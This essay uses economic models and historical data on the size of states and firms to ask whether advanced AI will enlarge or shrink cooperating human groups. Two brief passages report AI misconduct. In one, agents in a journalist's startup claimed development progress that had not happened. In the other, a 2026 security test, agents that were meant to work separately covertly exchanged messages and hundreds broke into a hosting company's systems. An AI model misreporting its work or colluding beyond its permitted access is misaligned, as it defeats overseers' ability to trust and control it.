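# Will advanced AI enlarge or shrink the largest group of people able to cooperate?

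## What counts as a cooperating group, and what limits its size

Social scientists use "cooperation" broadly to mean bearing costs so that both oneself and others gain. Humans cooperate more than other mammals do, and with far more partners. *The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2021) describes how societies grew from small communities to vast states over the last 12,000 years, at different speeds on different continents. Some groups still cooperate only within the hamlet or extended family.

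Whether artificial intelligence (AI) will raise or lower the number of people who can cooperate is a newer question. Some forecasters expect larger groups, because software that translates, bargains, drafts contracts and checks compliance would make it easier for strangers to deal with one another. Others expect the same software to divide the public and strengthen small factions, or to do so much of the work that nobody needs to organise millions of people any more. These forecasts often use different definitions of a group and different ways of measuring it.

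### Groups and their two sizes

A cooperating group is a set of people who regularly make sacrifices for joint gains under shared rules. It can be a state, a firm, an alliance or a market.

Researchers differ over the "costs and gains" part. Henrich and Muthukrishna require only that people help others at a personal cost. Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (2021), in *Cooperation in large-scale human societies*, also require the helper to benefit overall, and call the behaviour altruistic if he doesn't. Suppose a villager gives a day's labour to a shared ditch. He has cooperated in their sense if the extra water on his own field is worth more than the day, and been altruistic if it is worth less. Either way, a neighbour who stayed at home and took the water did better than he did, so there is always a temptation to free-ride, or take the benefit without contributing.

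Rules can change these payoffs. A fine for absentees, for example, makes staying at home the worse choice. Powers and colleagues think that people, unlike other animals, can play a political game over what the rules will be and then an economic game under the rules they have made. That is why shared rules belong in the definition.

Only people count towards the size of the group. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which proposed a research field on how AI can help people and machines cooperate, includes machines among the cooperators. For a question about numbers of people, it is simpler to treat an AI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as bargaining, on someone's behalf) as belonging to whoever it acts for.

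A group's feasible size is the largest number of people who could keep cooperating using the available technology and institutions. Its actual size is the number who do cooperate. When the United Kingdom left the European Union in 2020, the Union's actual size fell by more than 60 million people, but the telephones, courts and customs systems that had served the larger membership remained, so its feasible size presumably did not change.

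Statistics record only the actual size of groups. If a group has lasted, its size was feasible, so the limit is at least that high, but nobody can tell how much larger the group might have been. The claim that AI raises the limit is therefore rather hard to refute, and a fall in membership is weak evidence that the limit has fallen.

### Why the answer depends on the kind of group

A state such as India or China has 1.4 billion people, nearly all of whom joined by being born there, and one set of laws covers them all. Whether they all count as cooperating depends on how much the definition requires. Almost everyone counts if paying sales tax and driving on the correct side of the road are enough, but far fewer do if people must take part in something like a flood-relief effort. Henrich and Muthukrishna say modern nation states routinely cooperate on a scale of thousands or even millions of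 people, far short of a billion.

The size of a military alliance can be measured by how many people it covers or by how many negotiate its terms. NATO, which Sweden joined in 2024 as its thirty-second member, covers nearly a billion people, but governments do the bargaining, and most citizens contribute through their taxes with little thought. A tool that helped the existing members agree terms with one more state could add tens of millions of people to the alliance while hardly changing what any of them does.

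World trade reaches most people and requires very little agreement. People now rely on exchange for nearly everything, from food to medical care, and as Powers and colleagues point out, they often exchange with strangers. A buyer in Lagos and a seller in Hanoi don't have to share a school curriculum or a foreign policy, and they trade partly because they want different things.

A company of 12 people might run 10,000 AI agents. Counted by payroll, the group has 12 members, but its managers have to coordinate 10,012 workers, including the agents. The company may also have hundreds of thousands of customers, who belong to the same market but not to the firm.

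One person can belong to all four of these at once. Even in traditional societies, the boundaries depend on the task. Henrich and Muthukrishna mention communities that cooperate only in warfare and fishing, while others just downstream, in the same ecology, cooperate only in house building and communal rituals. So there may be no single answer to whether AI enlarges the largest group, since it could widen trade and break up states in the same decade.

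### What sets the size

Large groups are useful because some things get cheaper or better with more people. Members can specialise, and they can share costs that hardly depend on how many people benefit, such as the cost of developing a vaccine. Kristensen, Ohtsuki and Chisholm (2022), in *Ancestral social environments plus nonlinear benefits can explain cooperation in human societies*, describe the typical pattern as increasing returns while cooperators are few and diminishing returns once they are many. For example, a tenth worker may make it possible to build a dam, but a thousandth would mostly get in the way.

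The gains must be weighed against the coordination cost, which is what a group spends on communicating, deciding, monitoring and enforcing. This cost usually rises with size. A group of 12 people has 66 pairs who might need to talk, while a group of 1,200 has 719,400. Organisations have managers and elected representatives partly so that every pair doesn't have to talk, but they cost money too. It is less clear how steeply cooperation gets harder as groups grow. *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* lists overharvesting of shared resources among the dangers of large societies, but notes that experiments on reputation and punishment, two popular remedies, have mainly used fairly small groups.

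The transaction cost is the part of the coordination cost that falls on a single deal. It consists of finding a partner, bargaining and enforcing the agreement. Someone selling a second-hand bicycle, for example, has to photograph it, answer messages, haggle, and wait at home for a buyer who may not come. If this is more trouble than the bicycle is worth, the owner won't sell it, even if someone nearby would have been glad to buy it.

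Another obstacle is the commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit all sides fails because one side could later break it without penalty. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a driver who is waiting for a parking space and blocking the cars behind. He would let them pass if he could be sure that none of them would take the space. They have no way to guarantee this, so nobody moves. Even perfect communication would not help, because nothing would bind the drivers to what they said. Countries face the same problem when they agree to share medical supplies and then come under great pressure to renege in a pandemic. Ordinary trade involves a smaller version of it, because one party has to hand over its goods before it gets anything back.

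AI software that finds buyers and haggles for its owner directly reduces transaction costs. But solving a commitment problem requires penalizing people who break the deal or making it impossible to break, and easier communication doesn't do either.

In large groups, one common policy must also serve many people who want different things, which leaves some of them worse off. This happens, for example, when a country must choose a language for its schools. Of the limits on group size, this seems to be the one AI is least likely to remove. Translation can help people understand precisely what their neighbours want, but it doesn't make them want the same things. Perhaps AI could tailor some policies to each person, but those would no longer be common policies, and some decisions, such as where to draw a border or whether to declare war, must apply to everyone.

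Competition from rival groups, by contrast, favours larger groups. People will accept considerable sacrifice and compromise if the alternative is being conquered by a larger neighbour or bankrupted by a larger competitor. Dafoe and colleagues call competition between groups one of the greatest drivers of cooperative skill, and think it plausibly lay behind the major steps in both biological and cultural evolution. Powers and colleagues instead emphasise new rules that self-interested people devised so that helping others would still benefit the helper as societies grew.

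If rivalry was the main reason groups grew, then weapons that need few soldiers would remove a reason for them to stay large. If better rules were the main reason, making rules easier to create might be enough to keep groups growing. Economists have formally modeled parts of this trade-off, but even without the models, it implies that easier coordination makes groups larger only if the other forces affecting their size stay the same.

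### Does better cooperation mean wider cooperation?

Dafoe and colleagues propose that large, broadly distributed increases in cooperative skill tend to make people better off overall. They add that such skill will plausibly favour larger and more inclusive cooperation.

They offer three reasons. First, cooperation by definition helps those who cooperate, so harm to outsiders has to be large to outweigh that benefit. Second, cooperative skills add up when everyone gains them. Skill at threats and deception tends to grow alongside them, but should largely cancel out, just as two chess players who train equally hard stay evenly matched. Third, larger cooperative structures seem to have done better historically than small parasitic ones, from single cells to multicellular organisms and from tribes to cities, states and globalisation.

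They caution that a group can use its cooperation against everyone outside it. Cryptocurrencies and reputation systems on the darkweb make it easier for criminals to trade. Bidders at an auction cooperate when they rig the price. A country that becomes more cohesive may become more dangerous to its rivals.

The historical reason looks like the weakest of the three for forecasting. The human part of that record comes from times when a larger state or firm needed more people to farm, fight or keep its books. If machines can do this work, the record is of little use for predicting whether the next structure will need members. Much also depends on the condition "broadly distributed", since a skill that one faction acquires first doesn't cancel out.

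### Four outcomes

There are at least four ways this could go, and more than one could happen at once in different kinds of group.

| Outcome | People who could cooperate | People who do | Work that gets done |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Larger human groups | More | More | More |
| (b) Division into smaller groups | Fewer, or no change | Fewer in each group | Uncertain |
| (c) Large organisations containing few humans | Uncertain | Few inside the organisation | As much or more |
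| (d) Large groups that people could form but no longer need | As many or more | Fewer | As much or more |

If AI mainly makes coordination easier and people still have reasons to join together, human groups would probably grow. The hard part may be extending cooperation across group boundaries. People who punish free-riders can sustain cooperation within a group, but *Free mobility across group boundaries promotes intergroup cooperation* treats how cooperation comes to extend between groups as an open question. Its title names one possible answer, which is letting people move freely between groups.

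A group can divide even if none of its members becomes less cooperative. De Dreu and colleagues (2023) studied collectives that contain smaller groups, such as work units within companies and neighbourhoods within cities. They identified parochial prosociality, roughly a readiness to help one's own small group first, as a cause of break-up and of conflict between groups. Tools that make it easier to cooperate within factions, meaning smaller groups that pursue their own ends against the rest, could break up the larger group.

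There are some early cases of large organisations with few humans. Mint's *These AI-native companies have tiny staffs and fewer bosses* describes Pointhound, a firm that helps people book flights with credit-card points. It has four full-time staff and a fleet of AI agents, and 750,000 people used its products last year. The founder's earlier company, which rented out furniture, employed about 150 people at its peak. That comparison overstates the agents' effect, because renting out furniture takes physical labour that finding flight deals doesn't. But the founder also estimates that Pointhound could increase its sales tenfold with perhaps two more hires.

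ClickUp, a maker of productivity software, is a less extreme case. Lazzaro (2026) reports in *Outnumbered* that it has around 3,000 internal agents and 1,300 employees, and calls the ratio roughly three to one, though the figures give about 2.3. The employees now deal with each other less directly. Those who want a decision from the chief executive must first work through the problem with an agent that stands in for him. Each agent has a human owner who is responsible for it, and no agent can delete anything.

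The extreme case is a firm with no human employees, which BCG, a consultancy, has sketched while conceding that the topic is still conceptual. The journalist Evan Ratliff tried something close to it. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes how Ratliff's agents reported progress on an app when no development work had taken place, and how a joke about a company trip set off more than 150 planning messages before he shut them down. The company had earned nothing. Agents evidently have coordination problems of their own. Lazzaro also cites a 2026 study by Mercor, an AI training firm, in which every agent failed most of the workplace tasks it received. Because the technology changes quickly, these results count more against the claim that such firms work well now than against the claim that they will.

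A firm like Pointhound has four people instead of 150, but it is part of a large market in which hundreds of thousands of customers deal with it under shared rules. It would therefore be a mistake to count it simply as shrinkage. Calling it growth would be just as odd, because most of the extra work involves no extra colleagues.

The bucket line is an older example of the last outcome. The residents of a street could still form a line and pass buckets of water to a burning house, but they don't because there is a fire service. Telephones may even have increased the feasible size of the line, while its actual size has dropped to zero. A country might likewise be able to raise an army of millions but rely on machines instead. Because the two sizes move in opposite directions, neither "growth" nor "shrinkage" describes the result. It isn't division either, since nothing has set the members against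 one another. Such a group could in principle form again if needed, provided that people still remembered how.

### Whom an aligned AI would serve

AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems whose goals fit human ones, raises the question of which humans, and so of how large a group an AI should serve. Miller (2022), in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, argues that people are not aligned with each other at any level above the individual, which would make it very hard to align an AI with humanity in general. Dearnaley (2025), in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, gives an answer that depends on how far cooperation extends. On this view, an AI is a tool for its makers, as a dam is for beavers. A dam serves the family that built it, but humans live in societies of non-relatives, and by their evolved sense of fairness every member of the society counts.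 Dearnaley concludes that an AI should serve all members of the society that made it roughly equally, and in a society that trades across the globe, that means every human being.

A commenter objected that anyone who derives values from evolutionary psychology will probably end up closer to tribalism than to universalism, which the commenter called a late and strange development. Dearnaley agreed that this was true on the savannah. But he suggested that in a culture of eight billion people with nuclear-armed alliances, it is intelligent to treat the whole species as the tribe, because extinction is permanent. He argued that the old instinct for a tribe of about 150 people (Dunbar's number, roughly how many relationships one person can keep up) no longer serves anyone well. The commenter replied that technologically advanced tribalists are destroying each other right now.

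The objection seems partly right. Dearnaley's reply appeals to prudence, which is a good reason to include everyone, but a different one from the evolved fairness the argument started with. People also trade with many strangers they don't consider members of their own society. And if all of humanity belongs to the group because of trade, then people nobody needs to trade with anymore have a weaker claim to belong.

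## What economic models predict about group size

Economists have separate models of why countries are smaller than the world and why firms are smaller than the economy. In both, a group grows until the drawbacks of adding more people outweigh the benefits. But these drawbacks and benefits differ for countries and firms, so AI that makes coordination easier could enlarge firms while shrinking countries.

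### States: one bill and one policy

*On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) contains the best-known model of states. In the model, the world's people are spread evenly along a line of length 1. A person's position on the line represents both where she lives and the kind of government she wants, so the farther apart two people live, the less they agree about government. Each country has one government, which costs k regardless of how many people it serves, and the citizens split the cost equally.

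Now cut the line into N equal countries. The world has N governments to pay for and its population counts as 1, so each person pays kN in tax. Each government does best to sit in the middle of its country. Someone in the capital then gets exactly the policy she wants, someone at the border is half a country away from it, and the average distance is a quarter of a country, or 1/(4N). Write g for what the public good is worth to a person who gets precisely what she wants, and a for how quickly that value fades with distance. The average person then loses ga/(4N) because the policy isn't quite hers, and her total cost is

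kN + ga/(4N)

More countries raise the first term and lower the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives the efficient number of countries:

N = √(ga/4k)

Suppose ga is 1 and k is 0.01. The efficient number of governments is then five, and the average person loses 0.05 to tax and 0.05 to disagreement. Under a single world government, she would lose 0.01 to tax and 0.25 to disagreement.

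If AI halves k, the cost of government, the efficient number of states rises to about seven. If it instead halves a, the cost of difference, perhaps by tailoring some public services to each region, the number falls to about 3.5, or three or four in practice. AI that makes government cheaper therefore shrinks states, because people put up with one another's policies in order to share that cost, while AI that eases differences enlarges states. The square root dampens both effects. For one world state to be more efficient than two in this example, the cost of difference would have to fall by more than 90%.

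*The Economics of Political Borders* (Spolaore 2012) splits the cost of government into a fixed part and a part that each extra citizen adds. Only the fixed part affects the predicted size of countries, because citizens pay the per-person cost in a country of any size. So software that lowers the cost of processing benefit claims shouldn't change borders, but software that lowers the cost of drafting a legal code or running a central bank might.

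The model also leaves out coordination costs that rise with size, which optimists about AI have very much in mind. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2004) defend the omission in *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries*, arguing that administrative and congestion costs bind only in very large countries, whereas the median country had fewer than six million people. That is reasonable for explaining the typical country, but less so for studying the largest group. If bureaucratic muddle harms people as much as disagreement does, and grows with the country in the same way, the efficient number of countries in the example rises from five to seven. AI that cleared up the muddle would bring it back to five. Whether cheaper coordination makes states larger or smaller thus depends on whether it reduces a fixed cost or one that grows with size.

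### Who draws the borders

Nobody draws borders to minimise the world's total costs, and Spolaore gives a simple example of how voters can reject the efficient arrangement. Three equally populous regions, North, Center and South, can each have their own government or share one. Suppose the fixed cost of government is $300 a head for a region on its own and $100 a head in a union, so the union saves everyone $200. The union adopts the Center's policies, which northerners and southerners dislike as much as losing $240 each. They are therefore $40 worse off in the union and vote to leave, two regions against one. The breakup is inefficient because it costs each person in the Center $200, while one northerner and one southerner together gain only $80.

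A union is efficient in this example as long as the disagreement costs no more than the $300, but voters keep it only while the disagreement costs less than $200. Between those amounts, the Center could pay the other regions to stay. If each of its citizens paid $160, each northerner and southerner would receive $80, and all three regions would be $40 a head better off than if they separated. Such payments are rare. It is hard to measure how much people dislike a policy, and a government can stop paying once the region has given up its chance to leave, which is the commitment problem again. Italy and Austria addressed that problem in a 1971 treaty by agreeing to take disputes over the German-speaking province of Bolzano to the International Court of Justice.

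Without credible payments, democracy produces too many countries. Dictatorship tends to produce too few, because rulers gain from having more taxpayers and don't have to care much about the unhappy ones. Alesina and colleagues calculate how many countries result when each ruler maximises his own revenue but must keep some fraction of his subjects tolerably content. With the numbers used above, rulers who need half their subjects produce five countries, which is the efficient number, and rulers who need only a tenth produce about two. Voters who can secede freely would create at least seven. Technology and tastes are the same in all these cases, so AI could change the size of states just by changing whom rulers have to please.

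### Why open trade favours smaller states

A large country used to offer its people a large market. If countries trade freely, people in a small country have access to the same market, which removes one reason to put up with distant fellow citizens in a large one. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2000) conclude in *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration* that trade liberalisation and separatism occur together.

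Their later version of the argument adds two quantities to the model. One is openness, ω, which runs from 0 (no foreign trade) to 1 (borders don't matter to trade). The other is B, the income per person when trade is completely open. The efficient number of countries becomes

N = √((ga − 4(1 − ω)B)/4k)

When ω is 1, this is the same as the earlier formula. If ga stays at 1 and k at 0.01, and B is 0.2, the efficient number is about two without foreign trade, about four at half openness, and five with fully open trade.

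AI would probably raise ω by making trade between countries easier. Economists have found that trade is much denser within countries than between them, even without tariffs. Alesina and colleagues list different languages, different legal standards and the difficulty of enforcing contracts abroad among the possible reasons. Translation software and AI agents that bargain cheaply could reduce these obstacles. But AI might also raise B by making everyone more productive, which would have the opposite effect on the efficient number of countries. When trade is only half open, more productive people gain more from a bigger domestic market, so doubling B in the example cuts the efficient number from four to two. Alesina and colleagues acknowledge that the net effect is ambiguous if technical progress also lowers trade barriers or makes government cheaper.

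The evidence for the trade result is decent but not conclusive. Across countries, size raises incomes more where the economy is closed, and openness raises incomes more in small countries than in large ones. Spolaore adds that small countries have a particular interest in keeping trade free, so part of the link between openness and small states presumably exists because small states choose freer trade.

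If the result is right, the market can grow while the state shrinks. For example, if AI opened trade completely and a country of 100 million split into five equal countries, the largest group sharing a government would fall to 20 million people. The group trading under shared commercial rules would not shrink and would probably grow.

### Firms: why one of them doesn't employ everyone

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets work, and why a single firm doesn't do everything. He answered that buying work on the market brings transaction costs. A firm avoids many of them by having employees do the work, but somebody has to manage those employees, and managers get worse at it as they take on more. A firm therefore grows until one more task costs as much to organise inside as to buy outside.

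By this reasoning, AI could make firms smaller or larger. Agents that negotiate at low cost should shrink firms by making it easier to buy from outside suppliers, while AI that makes managing easier should enlarge them.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a paper from Google DeepMind, model the second effect. Their central move is to separate competence, meaning how well a worker does a task, from coordination, meaning how well workers combine as their number grows. A worker can be a person or a copy of an AI system. In their worked example, a firm with m workers has

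output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^y × 1/(1+m)

L is the firm's competence. The second factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises steeply at first and then levels off. The third is what workers gain by building on one another's output, which depends on y, their average coordination ability. The last reflects attention, which each worker has to spread over more colleagues as the firm grows. The paper acknowledges that the formula is a little ad hoc and stresses that none of its results are forecasts.

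The last two factors combine into (1+m)^(y−1), which is a drag on output whenever y is below 1. As a firm takes on workers, the proportional gain from dividing the work more finely is 1.75/(1+m)² and the proportional loss from the drag is (1−y)/(1+m). Output per worker peaks where these are equal, so the best size is

m = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

When y is 0.75, the paper's assumption for ordinary specialists, the best group size is 6. It rises to 16.5 at 0.90, about 57 at 0.97 and 174 at 0.99. The best size grows faster as y approaches 1, so going from 0.97 to 0.99 adds well over a hundred workers, compared with about ten for going from 0.75 to 0.90.

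At exactly 1 the drag disappears, and output per worker keeps rising with firm size, but only towards a ceiling, because the gains from dividing up the work run out. Above 1 there is no ceiling. Each additional worker adds more to the others' productivity than he subtracts by taking up their attention, so a larger firm always beats a smaller one until it runs out of customers. Imas and colleagues show that in a very large market nearly all output then ends up in a single firm. Below 1, firms stay limited in size, and a growing market has more of them. Two AI systems with nearly identical scores on a test of coordination, such as 0.99 and 1.01, would therefore produce very different industries.

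### Why cleverer AI can shrink firms

Competence, L, doesn't appear in the formula for the best group size. If everyone became twice as good at their tasks, output would double at every size, so the best size would stay the same.

AI's skill at tasks can still affect group size through who gets hired. Suppose a firm whose people coordinate at 0.90 has a best size of 16 or 17. AI then becomes so good at the tasks that the firm replaces half its people with it, even though the AI coordinates only at 0.75. Average coordination drops to 0.825 and the best size falls to 9, of whom four or five are human. The firm is more productive and has lost about three-quarters of its people, though it is no worse at managing humans.

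When AI coordination improves, the firm grows, but mostly by adding AI, because people are in limited supply and firms compete for them, whereas anyone who can pay for the computing can run another copy of an AI. The formula also uses the workers' average coordination score, so one superb coordinator has little effect. In the paper's example, two groups of six specialists each add a coordinator who scores 0.97 but is poor at everything else. This raises the average to 0.78 and the best size from six to seven, which makes room only for the coordinator. To raise the limit much further, nearly every worker has to coordinate superbly, and a firm can't achieve this by copying its best people.

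Past the break, employing people reduces a firm's output, and the percentage lost grows with the size of the firm. Suppose the AI copies coordinate at 1.05 and one worker in 27 is a typical human, who coordinates at 0.78. The humans lower the average by about 0.01, which reduces output by 4.5% in a firm of 100 workers and by 13% in a firm of a million. They would have to be much better at their tasks to make up for this loss.

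In the paper's main example, however, human specialists keep working in a smaller market alongside the giant AI firm, while human coordinators lose some or all of their work. Under a different assumption about what people could earn elsewhere, all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once when AI coordination reaches about 0.85, well before the break, because firms made up of AI can then undercut firms made up of people. If AI coordination improves past 1, even the giant firm starts to shrink, because fewer AI copies can serve all the customers.

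Current AI seems to be far below the break. Imas and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate that the output of AI teams grows as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. In their example that power is y, so the best team would have between two and five copies. They think the estimate probably understates the value of such teams, since the main reason to run many agents at once is to finish sooner. They also chose the 1.75 themselves. But only a very large error would put today's systems above 1.

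### Two other routes to larger firms

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) suggests that human nature limits the size of firms. People communicate slowly, know more than they can put into words, and often prefer to avoid work. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and designers can in principle build them without any desire to shirk.

Hadfield and Koh expect firms to grow partly through learning. When one agent gets better at its job, the firm can copy the improvement to all the others, so costs keep falling as the firm produces more. They also describe how firms could grow across industries. If skills learned in one market carry over to others, and AI makes it cheap to combine many skills in one firm, an economy of specialised firms could switch rather suddenly to a few large ones that do almost everything. Imas and colleagues look at a single product, where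 the sudden change comes from coordination alone. Neither work treats large firms as bad in themselves, and Hadfield and Koh note that a large firm need not have market power.

A third argument is about who should own assets. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is scattered among people on the spot. The paper models a headquarters and several local managers, who might each run a café. No contract can cover everything, so each party's effort depends on what it could get if the deal failed. As long as only the manager knows what the neighbourhood likes to eat, the café's ovens are useless to headquarters without her knowledge. It is then best for her to own the café, because she will work harder to learn local tastes if she does.

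AI changes this if it can get the knowledge out of her head and into a database. Headquarters can then own both the café and the knowledge, and plan all the cafés together. Whether it should depends on how much joint planning multiplies the value of people's effort (λ), how much of that value a manager could realise alone (α), and how many of the N cafés headquarters can keep track of (K). Central ownership is certain to be better if

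λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1))

With 100 cafés, an α of 0.2 and a headquarters that can follow 25 of them, joint planning must make effort 4.8 times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, joint planning need only make effort 1.2 times as valuable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

They acknowledge that the same technology can have the opposite effect. If headquarters' expertise also fits into a database, a café's manager can have a copy, and an independent café might then do what once took a chain. They think central control still works better where sites depend heavily on one another. That seems plausible for a delivery network but less obvious for cafés, which mostly operate independently of one another.

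A larger firm also means something different in this model than in the other two. When the chain buys out the hundred managers, the number of people under one set of rules goes from one to a hundred, but nobody has started working with more people than before, and the managers now have less say. The models also differ on what to conclude from the finding that teams of AI agents often do no better than a single good one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think this favours centralisation, because one mind can make all the decisions. Imas and colleagues think it means that y is low and firms should stay small. Both can be right, since Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are discussing where decisions are made, and Imas and colleagues are discussing how many workers carry them out.

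### Comparing the models

In these models, group size depends on a tradeoff between the benefits of being larger and the problems that size creates. A larger state spreads the fixed cost of government over more citizens, but they disagree more. If AI makes government cheaper, it reduces this benefit and favors smaller states. A larger firm can divide work into more tasks, but its workers are harder to coordinate. If AI makes coordination easier, firms can grow, but the added workers could be AI copies rather than people.

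| What AI changes | Model | Effect on size | Effect on the number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of government falls | Alesina and Spolaore | Smaller states | Fewer in each state |
| Cost of difference falls | Alesina and Spolaore | Larger states | More in each state |
| Trade across borders gets easier | Alesina and colleagues | Smaller states, wider markets | Fewer in each state, as many or more in the market |
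| AI gets better at tasks only | Imas and colleagues | Firms the same size or smaller | Usually fewer in each firm |
| AI coordinates better than people | Imas and colleagues | Larger firms, and one giant past the break | Few in the giant firm |
| Local knowledge becomes transferable | Brynjolfsson and Hitzig | Larger firms, through takeovers | More under one owner |

Only two of the six changes clearly put more people under one government or one owner. One is a lower cost of difference, which AI may do little to cause. The other enlarges the group by taking decisions away from most of its members. The more hopeful prediction is that markets will widen.

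### When the assumptions fail

The model of states takes people's tastes as given, but tastes change, and governments help to change them. Spolaore points out that the split between Protestants and Catholics once shaped borders in the Low Countries, where language now matters more. He adds that rulers who depend on popular consent have a stronger motive to make their subjects alike, through schooling, propaganda or force. The Ottoman sultans, who relied less on such consent, could tolerate a good deal of variety.

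If AI makes persuasion easier as well as administration, a falls along with k. If both halve, the efficient number of states stays at five, so the prediction that cheaper government shrinks states fails when a falls enough to offset the fall in k. If AI instead feeds each region its own version of events, so that a doubles while k halves, the number rises to ten. The number still depends on the ratio of a to k. The trade result also holds in a weaker form, because opening trade favours smaller states whatever people's tastes are.

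The model also assumes that nobody uses force. Spolaore relaxes this by letting the North and South fight the Center for independence, with each side choosing how much to spend on weapons. Write x for the cost of disagreement divided by the fixed cost of government for a region on its own. Once x is above two-thirds, the rebels win with probability

(x − 2/3)/(x − 1/3)

In the earlier example, with $240 of disagreement and a fixed cost of $300, x is 0.8 and the rebels win 29% of the time. If AI halves the fixed cost, x rises to 1.6 and they win 74% of the time. So in this model, lowering the fixed cost of government makes states more likely to break up, even when rebels have to fight to secede.

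The threat of conquest favours large states, because defence is largely a fixed cost and a dangerous neighbour raises it. This threat weakens the trade result most, since a small country can prosper on foreign markets only if nobody blocks its ports or annexes it. If AI makes conquest easier, states might grow even while administration gets cheaper. If it instead gives small countries a cheap and reliable defence, the fixed cost falls, which strengthens the original prediction that states will shrink.

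Imas and colleagues suggest that AI might coordinate better than people because copies of an AI share one objective, while people have careers of their own to think about. For firms, that assumption is the weak point, since Hadfield and Koh stress that developers can't be sure what their systems are optimising for. Imas and colleagues themselves describe a security test in July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be working separately found a way to exchange 70,000 messages. About 700 of them went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents coordinated in large numbers, but not on the job they had been given, so an employer would gain nothing from it.

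If copies don't reliably pursue the firm's goal, y stays below 1 and the giant firm never appears. The rest of the model still holds, so there is a best size that rises with coordination but not directly with competence. The argument about ownership also partly holds, because a headquarters could use one capable system to keep track of all its cafés and wouldn't need thousands of systems to agree.

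Even copies that share a goal tend to make the same mistakes, and the formula doesn't account for this. In a firm of a thousand people, workers often catch one another's errors. Hadfield and Koh warn that errors among copies may not cancel out in this way. They point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped about $1 trillion off the markets in 15 minutes. An owner who took that risk seriously might keep a firm smaller than the formula implies, or keep more people in it.

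## What earlier technologies did to the size of states and organisations

Economists can model what happens to a group when one part of coordination becomes easier and everything else stays the same. Writing, coinage, the printing press and the telegraph each made some part of coordination easier, but they arrived alongside new crops, weapons and diseases, so their effects are hard to separate. But the historical record covers five thousand years and includes some enormous changes in the size of states.

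### Five thousand years on the map

The longest record comes from the political scientist Rein Taagepera, who measured the areas of states on historical maps. In *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, Taagepera (1997) uses "polity" for an independent political unit of any size, which he identifies as more or less any area that a historical atlas shows in a separate colour. He defends this as a serious definition. Historians mostly agree about these areas, and a researcher who takes borders from an atlas can't easily adjust them to suit a theory.

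| Date | Polity | Area (million km²) | Share of the world's land, without Antarctica |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3000 BC | Egypt | 0.25 | 0.2% |
| About 500 BC | Achaemenid Persia | 5.5 | 4% |
| AD 750 | Islamic Caliphate | 11.1 | 8% |
| 1309 | Mongol Empire | 24 | 18% |
| 1920 | British Empire | 35.5 | 27% |
| 1995 | Russia | 17.1 | 13% |

The record size for a state jumped around 3000 BC, again around 600 BC, and less clearly around AD 1600. Taagepera attributes the second jump to a breakthrough in governing at a distance. Persian kings gave provincial governors real power while keeping them from becoming independent princes, and used relay stations to send messages faster. A few centuries later, China split authority in each province among three officials who watched one another. For the period after 1600, he credits the magnetic compass and then the telegraph.

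About 200 states exist today, but most are tiny beside Russia or China, so counting them is a poor measure of how concentrated the world is. Taagepera therefore calculates an effective number of polities by squaring their total size and dividing by the sum of the squares of their individual sizes. For four states with 45%, 29%, 21% and 5% of the land, the effective number is 10,000/3,332, or about three. Measured by area, the effective number for the world fell from perhaps a million before the first states to 9 in 1925, then rose to 24 by 1995. The million is a rough guess, which assumes that groups of about ten people each controlled 100 square kilometres.

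Population matters more than area for a question about numbers of people, and it followed a different pattern. Measured by population, the effective number of states fell from about a thousand to about 5 by AD 100 and has shown no clear trend since. It was around 5 again after 1800 and had risen to 15 by 1995. Much of the later growth in area came from land where hardly anyone lives, such as Siberia, the Canadian tundra and the Australian desert.

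In 800 the Tang empire governed about 50 million of the world's 220 million people, or 23%. In 1995 China governed about 1.2 billion, or 21%. The largest state grew more than twentyfold because the human population did. Governing 1.2 billion people presumably takes tools that Tang officials lacked, so the feasible size of a state must have increased in absolute terms. But printing, telegraphs, telephones and computers did not bring a larger share of humanity under one government, as they should have if the difficulty of coordination were the main thing holding states back.

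Large states have not become more durable. Taagepera looked at 78 major polities that had risen and fallen, and measured how long each stayed above half its peak size. The median was 130 years, with no trend over five millennia.

Extending his curves forward gives a single world state around the year 4000. He is very sceptical of this, partly because a state can no longer set size records by absorbing wasteland. He also describes a worse forecast, made in 1967 by a scholar named Naroll, who gave even odds of a world state by 2200. Naroll assumed there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991.

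The lists behind the curves have gaps. According to Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020), they rest on research from the 1970s, which itself summarised older work, and later researchers had to add several empires, including Axum in East Africa and Srivijaya in South-East Asia. These problems are a good reason not to use the lists as a catalogue, but they affect the effective number less, because squaring gives the largest states most of the weight. Leaving out a state the size of Pakistan would change the 1995 figure by about 0.1%, though the error would be larger in centuries when the biggest states were smaller.

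### Information as the limit

Two statistical studies of why states grew reached different conclusions from much the same data. Both use Seshat: Global History Databank, in which researchers record features of past societies century by century, from population to postal services. The early entries involve a good deal of judgment. For the Egyptian town of Hierakonpolis, the researchers started from an area of at least 7.5 square kilometres and allowed a range around it, but they entered no figure for the proto-states that came next because their size kept changing.

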